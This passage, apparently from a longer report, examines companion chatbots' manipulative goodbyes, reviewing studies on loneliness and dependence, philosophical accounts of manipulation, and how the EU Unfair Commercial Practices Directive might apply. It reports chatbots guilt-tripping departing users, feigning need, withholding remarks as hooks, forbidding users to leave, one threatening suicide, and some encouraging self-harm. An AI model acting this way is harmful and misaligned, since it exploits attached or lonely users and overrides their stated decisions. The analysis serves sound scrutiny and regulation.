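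In a better-known trial of the same length, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. The trial is known mostly for this finding, but it is the least secure one, because participants decided for themselves how long to chat and loneliness may have driven the use instead. The associations were also small.

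In that trial's randomised comparison, however, people with the engaging voice chatted for longer than people with text, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4, but ended up less dependent once the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment is questionable because the voice itself affected how long people chatted. The advantage also faded among heavy users. Still, a design that lengthens conversations does not automatically make people more dependent. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as the holidays.

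Only one of these trials used an app from the farewell audit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the groups. In a survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika respondents had kept using the chatbot for at least a few days, and 9% were still using it. Among the word-game respondents, 62% had kept playing and 40% still were. Most people therefore stopped using Replika soon after the trial, whatever it said when they left. However, with fewer than 80 people in each group at the end, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and because participants were paid to try a companion, the results may not apply to people who seek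 one out.

An average can also hide a minority of users who are in real trouble. Shen and colleagues studied such users in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysing 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums in which people described compulsive chatbot use. Some were absorbed in role-play, some in a companion, and some in endless questions and answers. They reported symptoms also seen in other behavioural addictions, such as conflict with other parts of their lives and relapse after trying to stop. The researchers found the posts by searching for words like "addiction" and "hooked", so the study cannot show how common the problem is or what causes it. Some critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful category.

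Shen and colleagues trace the dependence in these accounts mainly to what they call the AI Genie, the experience of getting exactly what one wants with almost no effort, rather than to pleading by the chatbot. If they are right, a companion that let every user leave without protest could still be very hard to give up.

### Loneliness and wellbeing

Companion chatbots also help some people. De Freitas, who led the work on farewells, also co-wrote the main study in their favour, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). It attributes the benefit mainly to users feeling heard, more than to how competently the chatbot conversed. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which reviews this evidence, the relief from loneliness was temporary but appeared both after single sessions and over a week of use. It was greater than the relief from watching YouTube and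 similar to that from talking with a human stranger.

A longer trial was less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that University of British Columbia researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another new student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam did improve students' moods compared with journaling.

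The comparison may put the chatbot at a slight disadvantage. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the human pairs had briefly met face to face, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier chats. The same review cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion fared better than students without one. The findings are broadly compatible. A chat can ease a person's loneliness for an evening without reducing it two weeks later, and much depends on the product and on what the user would otherwise be doing.

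*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged with their chatbots had lower wellbeing, and in the statistical model, spending less time with other people accounted for most of this association. The study followed actual companion users for a useful length of time, but it cannot establish the direction of cause. It measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use, so people with less social contact may have turned to chatbots more. Engagement at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. Nearly 63% of the original participants also dropped out, and although Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, such corrections have limits.

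Even the favourable results do little to justify manipulative farewells, because none of these studies suggests that a companion has to resist a goodbye to comfort its users. If the benefit comes from feeling heard, users have already had it by the time they say goodbye.

### Serious injury

The most serious claim, which some families make in lawsuits, is that companion chatbots contribute to self-harm and suicide. Trials like those described above could not settle it, because such outcomes are rare, researchers screen and monitor participants to prevent them, and four weeks is a short time. The lack of experimental proof is therefore weak evidence that chatbots do not contribute to these outcomes.

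Staff of the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS) concluded in August 2026 that there is "little scientific evidence" of population-wide causal links between chatbot design features and emotional harm. They did report a growing body of correlations, along with case evidence. In one study of chat logs from 19 people who said chatbots had seriously harmed them, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56% of the cases where a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. In another study, which tested responses to adolescents' mental health emergencies, companion chatbots responded appropriately 22% of the time, compared with more than 80% for general-purpose chatbots.

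These figures are alarming, but mishandling suicidal messages is a different fault from pressuring users to stay, and a chatbot may have one without the other. JCOTS's own table of design features reflects this distinction. It links dependence and emotional manipulation to features that make it hard to end a conversation, and encouragement to violence or self-harm to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says.

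Farewell tactics could plausibly contribute to injury by keeping a vulnerable person talking for hours. JCOTS cites research suggesting that very long conversations make delusional thinking more likely and can cause a chatbot's safeguards to fail. An extra 82 seconds would hardly add to that risk, but nobody has measured how repeated pleas affect someone who is already attached and unwell.

JCOTS nevertheless recommends legislation. Its staff argue that lawmakers waited too long for evidence about social media, partly because the companies held the relevant data. The staff want the law to make chatbot providers disclose more.

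## When is a plea to stay manipulation and when is it ordinary warmth?

When a guest leaves dinner at nine, the host will probably say "so soon?", and nobody calls that manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues counted much the same reply from a companion app as a manipulative farewell. Critics of the apps need to explain the difference, because people choose companion apps for their warmth, and one that met every goodbye with indifference would be a poor product. Philosophers define manipulation in several ways, and whether the farewell tactics count as manipulation depends on the definition.

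### Three accounts

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) treat manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator affects someone's decision in a way that the person does not notice and could not easily discover, usually by exploiting a weakness such as a bias or a low mood. The person therefore does not fully know why they acted as they did. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open. A robber's victim, for example, knows why he is handing over his wallet. On this view, the deeper harm of manipulation is to autonomy, people's ability to act for reasons they recognise as their own, and it can occur even if they lose no money.

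Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes three "levers" that a manipulator can pull: belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant, desires follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from what he himself believes is its ideal setting. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn so that she will give way. He tells her nothing false, but he is trying to make his preference count for more than their agreement allows.

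*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, defines an attempt to influence a choice as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage the person's capacity for reflection. Without "sufficiently", the definition would cover a good friend who recommends something in a cheerful voice. The word also leaves the boundary vague, which Sunstein accepts because he thinks manipulation comes in degrees. A common sign of manipulation is that people feel betrayed, with good reason, when they learn what happened. His opening list of cases begins with a father who urges his adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising the child and how little time he himself may have left.

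All three works are older than today's companion chatbots. The table applies their definitions to three of the farewell tactics.

| Tactic | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty belief, desire or emotion (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Perhaps: the user cannot tell whether there is anything to say | Yes, if the company thinks the remark is not worth staying for | Mildly: it prompts a quick reaction |
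| Claim of being hurt: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | No, if the user sees what the plea is for | Yes: guilt is out of place if leaving hurts nobody | Probably: it works on pity |
| Pretended restraint: "No, you're not going." | No | Only if it aims at real fear or a false sense of duty | Doubtful: it is crude enough to make people stop and think |

### Where the accounts disagree

Accounts of manipulation disagree most about the open plea. On the hidden-influence account, a user who recognises a guilt trip and stays anyway has acted on a bad reason but has not been manipulated. The same is true of drivers who try to log off from Uber and stay on after it sends a message asking whether they are sure and pointing to high demand, because they can see what the message is for. It would be manipulation if Uber secretly timed these messages for days when a driver had a bill to pay.

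Other philosophers think this misses too much manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) points out that people commonly call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, though they are rather hard not to notice.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that a message's purpose must be open, as well as its words. Smokers who see a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet assume that health officials want them to stop smoking. If they learned that the alcohol industry had paid for the photograph to steer them towards drink, they would rightly feel manipulated, even though the photograph itself was always visible. Similarly, a user may take "I need you" as part of the character's affection, when a system like Chai's chose the line because people tended to reply to similar ones. Whether the plea is manipulative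 then depends partly on what the user knows about the business, which seems right, although it is awkward for a regulator.

On Noggle's account, the plea is the easiest of the three to condemn. Guilt is appropriate when leaving hurts somebody, and the company presumably does not believe that closing the app hurts its software. A friend who says "I'll miss you" is different because she will miss you. Drawing attention to something true and relevant is not manipulation, even if it is meant to stir emotion.

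The curiosity hook is harder to judge. In the experiments it kept people longest, yet it made them no more inclined to quit the app than a neutral goodbye did. If the promised remark is worth hearing, the user's curiosity is reasonable. If there is no such remark, the hook is a small deception. If the remark is mildly interesting and the app holds it back until the user tries to leave, the hook is closer to temptation, which Noggle counts as manipulation when the tempter wants someone to act against her own better judgment.

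A lack of complaints doesn't show whether a plea is manipulative, because effective hidden influence and harmless remarks should both draw few. A better check, suggested by Sunstein's test of betrayal, is to tell users afterwards why the app chose that line and see whether they mind. The experiments did not do this. In the last one, people who read the hook did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so users may recognise the persuasion without resenting it, as they do with a good advertisement.

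Pretended restraint fits none of the three accounts well. It hides nothing, and hardly anyone believes that an app can physically hold them back. Yet readers disliked it more than any other tactic. Theories that treat manipulation as pressure short of coercion explain this better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it without being convinced, because refusing has become awkward. A character that forbids the user to leave does something similar, because leaving now means defying the character.

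### Who is the manipulator?

All three accounts also assume a manipulator with a purpose, and it is not obvious who that is in the case of a chatbot. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* opens with the film *Ex Machina*, in which an android feigns love for an engineer so that he will help her escape. A language model that produces "I need you" has, as far as anyone can tell, no use for the user's company. The firm that runs the model does benefit, but perhaps nobody there asked for it to say this.

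According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klenk argues that a manipulator uses a method without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants. The alternative view, that manipulation requires intention, would favour companies that avoid finding out what their chatbots do. Chai's published training method closely fits Klenk's description, since a reply's score did not depend on whether it had given the user a good reason to write again. Carelessness of this kind is probably the most useful idea for judging engagement optimization, but it applies broadly, since a newspaper that tests headlines only for clicks would also be manipulating its readers.

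### "The user knows it is a machine"

Adults who use these apps generally know that the character is software, so a company can argue that nobody is fooled. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog gives grounds for doubting this defence in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015), which counts some software as robots because it raises similar consumer problems. He accepts that much about robots is familiar, since a company can use one to lie to customers or pressure them as salesmen always have, but robots also feel to people like social actors, which is new.

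Design can exploit that tendency. People trust robots with secrets and let them into their homes, and they get their ideas of what robots can do largely from films and books. Hartzog cites research in which children told a robot things they would not tell a parent or teacher. He also cites an earlier warning that programmers were using cognitive science to win trust their products did not deserve. He sees this as a consumer protection issue, and adds that some robots harm consumers even though nobody designed them to.

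Noggle's argument rests more on examples than on measurements, but later work supports its central point. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) describes the ELIZA effect, named after the 1966 program, in which people attribute feelings to a machine even when they know what it is. Telling users that they are talking to software can backfire, because some people, especially socially anxious ones, then trust it more and disclose more. In Noggle's terms, the woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide had a correct belief but an unfitting fear. He notes that people can be fully aware that someone is playing on their emotions and still give in.

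Companies cannot simply design away people's tendency to humanise machines. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) observes that this tendency is involuntary and that fluent language is enough to trigger it, even if no designer intended it. Every companion chatbot therefore relies on the tendency, including those that do people good. The charge of exploitation is stronger when a company uses it to discourage a user from doing something she has said she wants to do, such as going to bed.

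Attachment also gives a company power over people who understand what the product is. Literary Hub's *On what emotional attachment to robots might mean for the future* reimagines the film *Her*, whose hero falls in love with an operating system. In this version, the company tells him to buy a $20,000 upgrade or lose her. He would empty his savings to pay for it, even though he knows she is an operating system.

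### What the user asked for

A better defence is that the user wanted a devoted partner and got one. Sunstein thinks consent can justify manipulation, but transparency alone cannot. The philosopher Sarah Buss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that courtship is full of manipulation and that people who value their independence would not want to be rid of all of it. Teo and colleagues add that human warmth is essential to what a companion app offers, and that its benefits and harms presumably grow together.

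The defence that users consented to these pleas depends on what they requested. It works well for someone who picks one of Linky's "Yandere" characters. But someone who opens Replika for the first time has asked for a friend, and Noggle argues that genuine friendship requires people to renounce manipulating each other. A company that sells friendship can therefore hardly defend guilt trips as part of what it sells. People can also withdraw consent, and "I'm going to bed" is a fairly clear way to do it. Some users may like a partner who protests a little, but a single "I'll miss you" would satisfy them while leaving the decision to them.

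Role-play complicates this, because the goodbye may be part of the story. Most philosophers see nothing wrong with a play that works on the audience's emotions, or with a feint in football, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as exceptions to the presumption against manipulation. Similarly, a user who chooses a vampire story wants the vampire to bar the castle door. But theatre audiences can leave without the actors trying to stop them. Fiction is therefore a good defence of the restraint tactic when the goodbye could be a character's line, but not when the user says that she is logging off. If the chatbot cannot tell which she means, it could step out of the story and ask.

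### Small costs and enjoyment

Staying for another minute is a very small burden on the user, who can close the app whenever she likes. Sunstein acknowledges that manipulation is everywhere, in friendships as well as markets, and often does little or no harm, so he thinks that policing it in general would do more harm than good. He thinks the case for objecting is stronger when the manipulator is self-interested and when the attempt succeeds in bypassing people's judgment. Farewell tactics meet the first condition if the company profits from delay. They meet the second only in part, because many people in the experiment responded by repeating that they wanted to leave.

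A plea to stay can still be manipulative when it asks little of the user, though the wrong is less serious. Asking for so little may also be how the tactic works, since one more minute is always a small thing to give, even at two in the morning. In a 2025 theory summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle suggests that manipulative pressure operates through weakness of will, in which a person knows what she ought to do and gives in anyway.

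Sunstein allows that manipulation can be fun, and suspects that people who object to every form of it lack a sense of humour. He also holds that someone can be manipulated into buying a car and go on to love it, so a customer can be happy and still have been manipulated. Enjoyment did not explain why participants in the farewell experiment stayed, though it might explain why people stay when they have had the same companion for years.

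### Features of the hard cases

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a strict definition. Anne Barnhill, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that it is often more useful to ask which feature of an influence prompted the complaint. For companion chatbots, five features matter most.

- The message arrives as the user is leaving. She has already made a decision, and the message works against it.
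- It makes a false claim of need. "I enjoyed this" is a pleasantry, but "I exist only for you" gives her a responsibility that she does not have.
- The company gains if she stays, through adverts, a purchase or a renewed subscription. A host who says "so soon?" is not charging by the hour.
- The company knows of a weakness, such as loneliness or strong attachment, and the message plays on it. The more closely the app fits the plea to what a particular user has confided, the worse this is.
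- The user cannot switch the behaviour off. If clinging goodbyes were off until she chose them, the defence from consent would be much stronger.

In the first test case, the chatbot's begging when the user says goodbye has the first two features and usually the third. In the second, the chatbot declares its love mid-conversation and asks for nothing, which is closest to ordinary warmth, even if the declaration is untrue. In the third, the notification saying the chatbot is lonely reaches a user who has already left, and it has a price attached. She can probably turn notifications off, though Linky, for one, made that laborious.

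## Does the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibit the tactics?

The word "manipulation" does not appear in the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), so a court can apply the Directive without defining it. The court has to decide whether the conduct is a commercial practice and, if so, whether it appears in Annex I, a list of practices that are always unfair. A practice that is not on the list is unfair only if it is misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional diligence, and is also likely to lead the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. The main judgments on these tests concern a laptop, a courier and an insurance policy, so applying the tests to chatbots requires some analogy.

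Under Article 11(2), courts and authorities can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. This matters here because no published document shows a company telling its chatbot to plead with departing users. Such a plea can be unlawful even if the model picked it up from novels and nobody at the company wrote it.

### Is a chatbot's sentence a commercial practice?

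Article 2(d) defines a commercial practice as any act, omission, course of conduct or representation by a trader that is "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product". Under the current consolidated text, a product can be a digital service or digital content. The definition covers supply as well as sale, so the free tier of an app should count too.

The company's best objection is that the chatbot's messages are the product, not marketing for it, just as a novelist who ends a chapter on a cliffhanger is supplying a novel. Recital 7 of the Directive supports this by excluding practices that traders carry out primarily for purposes other than influencing transactional decisions. The objection works for dialogue in the middle of a story, but less well for a reply to "I'm logging off", because the Directive also covers what traders do while performing a contract, and the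 same message can both provide the service and market it. Similarly, a language teacher who spends the last five minutes of a paid lesson urging the pupil to book another is marketing her lessons while providing one.

The chatbot cannot be the trader, since Article 2(b) limits that term to natural and legal persons, and what it says counts as the company's act. On apps that offer a catalogue of characters, users write many of them, and a hobbyist who does so for fun is not a trader. But the company runs the model that produces each reply, so it can hardly avoid responsibility for a character's plea because a user described the character as clingy.

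The Directive also applies to traders outside the EU when their conduct affects the collective interests of consumers inside it, according to the Commission's guidance (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021). A company cannot avoid the Directive by choosing another country's law in its terms of service.

### Is staying in the chat a transactional decision?

Article 2(k) covers decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right, including decisions not to act. A user who says she is cancelling her subscription is plainly making such a decision, so the Directive can apply to a companion chatbot that responds by saying how much it would miss her. It is not obvious that a user who closes the app to go to sleep is making one, because she keeps the app on the same terms.

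The Court of Justice, which gives binding interpretations of EU law, read the definition of a transactional decision broadly in *Trento Sviluppo* (C-281/12, 2013). An Italian supermarket group had advertised a laptop at a promotional price, and a shopper who went to buy it found that the shop had none. The Court held that a transactional decision includes any decision "directly related" to the decision whether to buy, such as the decision to enter the shop.

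The Commission's 2021 guidance goes further and counts the decision to continue using a service, such as by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *European Commission issues updated guidance*, also notes the Commission's broad reading of the term. But the guidance does not bind courts, as the firm's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* points out, and a judge could decide that the Commission has stretched the definition too far.

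*Trento Sviluppo* only partly supports the Commission. Entering a shop is a step towards buying something, whereas staying in a chat is more like lingering once inside. On an advertising-funded app, a user who stays longer sees more adverts, so the extra time has a fairly direct economic effect. Under a flat subscription, extra time affects payment only by making renewal more likely, perhaps weeks later. The distinction matters because Article 1 gives the Directive's purpose as protecting consumers' economic interests.

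Esposito and Ferreira's *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* makes the fullest argument for the broad reading. It covers "hyper-engaging dark patterns", interfaces that use data analysis and behavioural quirks to keep people on a service longer. Infinite scroll is a typical component. The paper counts using a platform more often or for longer as a transactional decision, but it argues this only briefly, from the wide wording in *Trento Sviluppo* and the observation that such use benefits the platform financially. That financial benefit is safe to assume for Instagram or TikTok, but less so for a companion app that charges a flat fee.

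Article 2(k) also covers decisions to exercise a contractual right, and on its plain words that arguably includes a subscriber's decision to keep chatting. That reading is too broad, because every use of anything supplied under a contract would then qualify. A court would probably follow the guidance for an app that shows adverts or puts upgrade offers into the conversation, but might well not for one that charges a flat fee and sells nothing else.

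### The blacklist

None of this matters for the practices listed in Annex I, which are unfair regardless of their effect. Several of them sound much like what companion chatbots do.

| Item | What the Directive bans | Nearest tactic | Why it does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Making a consumer think that he has to sign a contract before he may leave the premises | "No, you're not going." | There are no premises and no contract to sign, and the user doesn't believe it |
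| 25 | Visiting the consumer's home and ignoring a request to leave | Carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye | A chat is not a personal visit |
| 26 | Persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email or other remote media | Notifications in the character's voice | It can fit, if there are enough of them and the user has not agreed to them |
| 30 | Explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless he buys | "I exist solely for you" | The plea concerns a character's existence, and the user is not being asked to buy |

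A court can't fill these gaps by analogy. Recital 17 describes Annex I as the full list of practices that are unfair without a case-by-case assessment, and only a revision of the Directive can change the list.

Item 26 is the one that a real app might breach. In *StWL Städtische Werke Lauf* (C-102/20, 2021), the Court of Justice applied it to adverts shown among the emails in a free inbox, if they were frequent and regular enough to be persistent and the user had not consented to them. Linky's dozens of notifications a day look persistent. The company would argue that users had allowed notifications on their phones, but that argument is weaker when the app has rewarded them with virtual currency for doing so and spread the controls over four settings. The word "solicitation" is another difficulty, because it fits an offer of a photo better than "I miss you", although both are meant to bring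 the user back.

Item 30 is more useful as evidence of how EU lawmakers think than as a rule about chatbots. A salesman breaks it by telling a customer that his own job depends on the sale, even if that is true. Lawmakers therefore decided that some appeals to pity are unacceptable in selling even when the need is real, which makes it harder for a company to defend appeals to pity on behalf of a character that has no needs.

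### False statements and hidden purposes

Article 6 bans practices that contain false information, or are likely to deceive the average consumer, about certain matters, including the product's main characteristics and the motives for the practice. "I need you" is false as far as anyone can tell, and presenting a reply as affection when the company selected it for engagement arguably misstates the motive. But most adults know the character is software, so a court would probably find that "I need you" does not deceive the average consumer.

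A court would more naturally treat a plea that nobody believes as pressure, since calling it misleading would be an odd use of the word. Read literally, though, the Directive's wording would still let the authority argue that the plea is misleading. False information can be enough without deception if it is likely to cause a transactional decision, and people do act on guilt that they know to be unfounded.

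The curiosity hook is a better candidate. If a chatbot promises "one more thing" but has nothing specific to say, the user has stayed for something that didn't exist. This could be hard to prove, because a language model can always produce another remark, and the company will point to whatever it produced. An offer to show a selfie is easier to check. If the picture is behind a paywall, the message left out the price, which is material information under Article 7 in an invitation to purchase. If the user thought the picture was a gift, the message might also fall under item 31 of the blacklist, which bans creating the false impression that a consumer will receive a prize or "equivalent benefit" when claiming it costs money.

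Esposito and Ferreira doubt that a company would also mislead users by failing to explain why its chatbot tries to keep them talking. They argue that information would not protect people from addictive design, because the design works whether or not they know about it. If so, the missing information did not cause the user's decision, and Article 7 does not apply. This argument is convincing for infinite scroll but less so for the hook. Someone who knew that the app uses such lines because people tend to answer them might ignore them and log off, though the farewell experiments did not test this.

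### Advertising inside the chat

Article 7 is far more effective when the hidden purpose is to sell something. Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot she has been sleeping badly, and it recommends a particular herbal tea because the manufacturer has paid for the mention. She thinks she is getting advice from something like a friend. Under Article 7(2), a trader misleads by omission if it fails to identify the commercial intent of a practice, the context does not already make that intent clear, and the omission is likely to affect a transactional decision. Buying the tea is clearly a transactional decision. An undisclosed paid recommendation is therefore very likely unfair, and an authority could establish this without the 2021 guidance.

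The blacklist again does not quite cover the tactic. Item 11 bans paid promotion disguised as "editorial content in the media", but a private conversation hardly counts as editorial content. Item 22 bans traders from falsely posing as consumers. A character that claims to drink the tea every night comes close to this, but the user knows that it cannot drink tea.

In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues that the law should prohibit undisclosed promotional content in affectionate exchanges and keep commercial and non-commercial conversation strictly separate. He thinks the loss to any one user will usually look trivial but that the practice could do great damage across many users, partly because people would no longer know which kind of conversation they were having. Some individual losses are larger, and he cites a report of a man who paid $10,000 for extras in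 a virtual-girlfriend app.

In the EU, Article 7(2) already contains much of the ban that Figueroa wants. But the Directive has no general rule against open advertising in a companion's voice. With a "sponsored" label, the user would know that the tea company had paid, but the suggestion would still come from a character she loves. Any objection to a labelled advert would have to argue that it puts pressure on her.

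Article 7 is harder to apply when a companion promotes its own company's paid extras. Someone who has used Replika for a week knows that selfies cost money, so the company can argue that the commercial intent was apparent. A court would have to judge on the facts whether it was apparent at that moment, in a message about loneliness.

### Pressure

Article 8 bans practices that use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct. Of the three, the Directive defines only undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, with or without physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

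A companion app has little power over a new user. Once a user is attached, the company controls a character she cares about, which it can change or withdraw, and it may hold a record of everything she has confided. This plausibly puts the company in a position of power over her. The farewell audit used new conversations with a simulated user who had no history with the app, so it recorded the tactics where the legal case against them is weakest.

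Lawyers disagree about what pressure means. Esposito and Ferreira discuss the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's view that a person cannot be under pressure without noticing it, so hidden manipulation is a kind of deception and falls outside Article 8. They reply that people may notice the pressure without understanding how it works, as with an offer that is about to expire. They also argue that lawmakers meant the concept to be broad and that the Court of Justice tends to favor the reading that better protects consumers.

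On Susser and colleagues' account, a companion chatbot's open plea may not count as manipulation, because the user can see what it is for. Under Hacker's reading of the Directive, that openness brings the plea within the law. Users notice when a crying character begs them to stay, so the dispute matters mainly for the curiosity hook, which entices people more than it presses them.

*Orange Polska* (C-628/17, 2019) gives some idea of how much pressure makes a practice aggressive. A Polish telephone company sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts to sign on the spot. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself, but would become so if the company or its courier behaved unfairly, for instance in a way that "makes that consumer feel uncomfortable or confuses his thinking". One of the Court's examples was a courier who tells the customer that he may get a bad evaluation from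 his employer if she doesn't sign. This fairly mild guilt trip is the best support in the case law for treating a guilt-inducing goodbye as undue influence. But unlike the user at bedtime, the courier's customer was about to take on a contract.

Article 9 lists factors for a court to weigh, several of which fit the tactics well. One is timing, which counts against a manipulative farewell because it arrives as the user is leaving. Another is persistence, which would count if the chatbot repeated the plea after a second goodbye. Threatening language is also a factor, and would cover the character that threatened suicide when its user tried to break up with it. So is any "onerous or disproportionate" barrier to ending a contract. One sad message before cancellation probably doesn't meet that description, but requiring the user to argue with the companion before she can cancel might.

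The factor concerning misfortune covers a trader who exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment, "of which the trader is aware". Those last words plainly refer to the trader's mental state, although Esposito and Ferreira write that nothing in the Directive's wording does. They argue more convincingly that the Court has not required every factor in Article 9 to be present, so an authority can make its case without this one. An authority that does rely on it will have to argue that a company is aware of what a user has told its chatbot, even if no employee has read the messages.

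The case is weakest on the word "significantly". In the experiment with Jessie, people who were told "I exist solely for you" stayed an extra 26 seconds on average, and most of those in the sample who wrote back after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving. They had made an informed decision and stuck to it. An authority could answer that Article 8 also protects freedom of conduct, and that having to say goodbye a second and third time restricts it. However, the definition of undue influence refers only to the ability to make an informed decision, so that answer fits harassment or coercion better. Persistent pleading might qualify as harassment, but a single plea would not.

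### Whose reactions count?

A court considers how the average consumer would react, rather than how the particular user felt. This consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" (recital 18). Under the same recital, the test is not statistical, so judges use their own judgment about the typical reaction and need no survey. A consumer this sensible seems unlikely to be troubled by a chatbot's expressions of feeling.

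In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, 2024), the Court of Justice kept the traditional definition of the average consumer but held that it allows for the possibility that cognitive biases impair that consumer's decisions. An Italian lender had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies, and the Italian authority objected that presenting them together skewed customers' choices. The Court held that selling the two products together was not automatically aggressive, or even unfair. An authority can therefore argue that the average consumer may feel guilty about leaving a chatbot, but it still has to show that the guilt is likely to change what that consumer does.

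Esposito and Ferreira reach a similar position from psychology. They argue that addictive design exploits the brain's response to anticipated rewards, which everybody has, so it affects average consumers as well as vulnerable ones. Their account fits the curiosity hook, which works by promising a reward. But they concede that lawyers lack guidance on translating empirical findings into legal terms such as "likely" and "material distortion". They cite a review of social media research in which roughly 10% to 15% of adolescents had negative effects on their wellbeing, a similar share had positive effects, and most had little or none. The law does not specify what these results mean for an average user.

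Article 5(3) of the Directive sets a separate rule for vulnerable consumers. A court takes the perspective of the average member of a clearly identifiable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader could reasonably foresee this. The group must be particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", a list that does not mention loneliness. *Definition of a particularly vulnerable consumer under Directive 2005/29/EC*, which examines the Court's judgments and Czech practice, includes situational causes such as acute distress, and the law firm Wiggin (2022) reports that the Commission's guidance treats vulnerability as "dynamic and situational". A court could accept that view, but it would have to interpret "infirmity" very broadly.

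Article 5(2) offers a simpler route. It judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer whom it "reaches or to whom it is addressed". A reply to a goodbye reaches only people who say goodbye to a chatbot, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues those people were far sadder at parting than the rest. The relevant consumer is then the average companion user who says goodbye. That user is probably more attached than the average adult, and the authority does not have to prove an infirmity. If an app advertises specifically to lonely people, the same article makes the average lonely person the standard. This argument follows the text closely and seems stronger than treating loneliness as a vulnerability under Article 5(3).

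Others are less hopeful about the current rules. Strycharz (2021), in *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*, finds that significant barriers in EU consumer law make such exploitation hard to address. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC consider the Directive weak in digital markets because its basic model is outdated. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) calls for a new definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online, and for the Directive to apply regardless of the type of harm a practice causes. The second proposal addresses a real limit of the Directive, since a user who loses sleep or sees less of her friends has not obviously suffered harm to her economic interests.

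### Professional diligence

A practice that is neither misleading nor aggressive can still be unfair under Article 5(2), the Directive's general clause. It must fall below professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect under "honest market practice" or good faith in the trader's field. It must also materially distort the average consumer's behaviour, or be likely to.

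The standard is honest practice, and a common practice may be dishonest. It is therefore not enough for a company to argue that manipulative farewells are normal in its market because the five main apps in the audit all used them. Esposito and Ferreira make a similar point about addictive design, arguing that people expect companies to respect their autonomy and that this expectation outweighs the trader's financial interest. The argument is more concrete for companion apps, because Flourish let users leave every time, and a company that has still not tested its own chatbot more than a year after the audit can hardly claim to have taken care.

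Distortion is again the difficult part, although the threshold is lower. The general clause requires a practice to impair an informed decision "appreciably", while Article 8 requires significant impairment. Some minimum effect is still needed, because recital 6 accepts that the impact of some practices may be negligible. The general clause fits the curiosity hook best, because the hook applies little pressure and may contain no provable falsehood. The hook also held people longest in the experiments.

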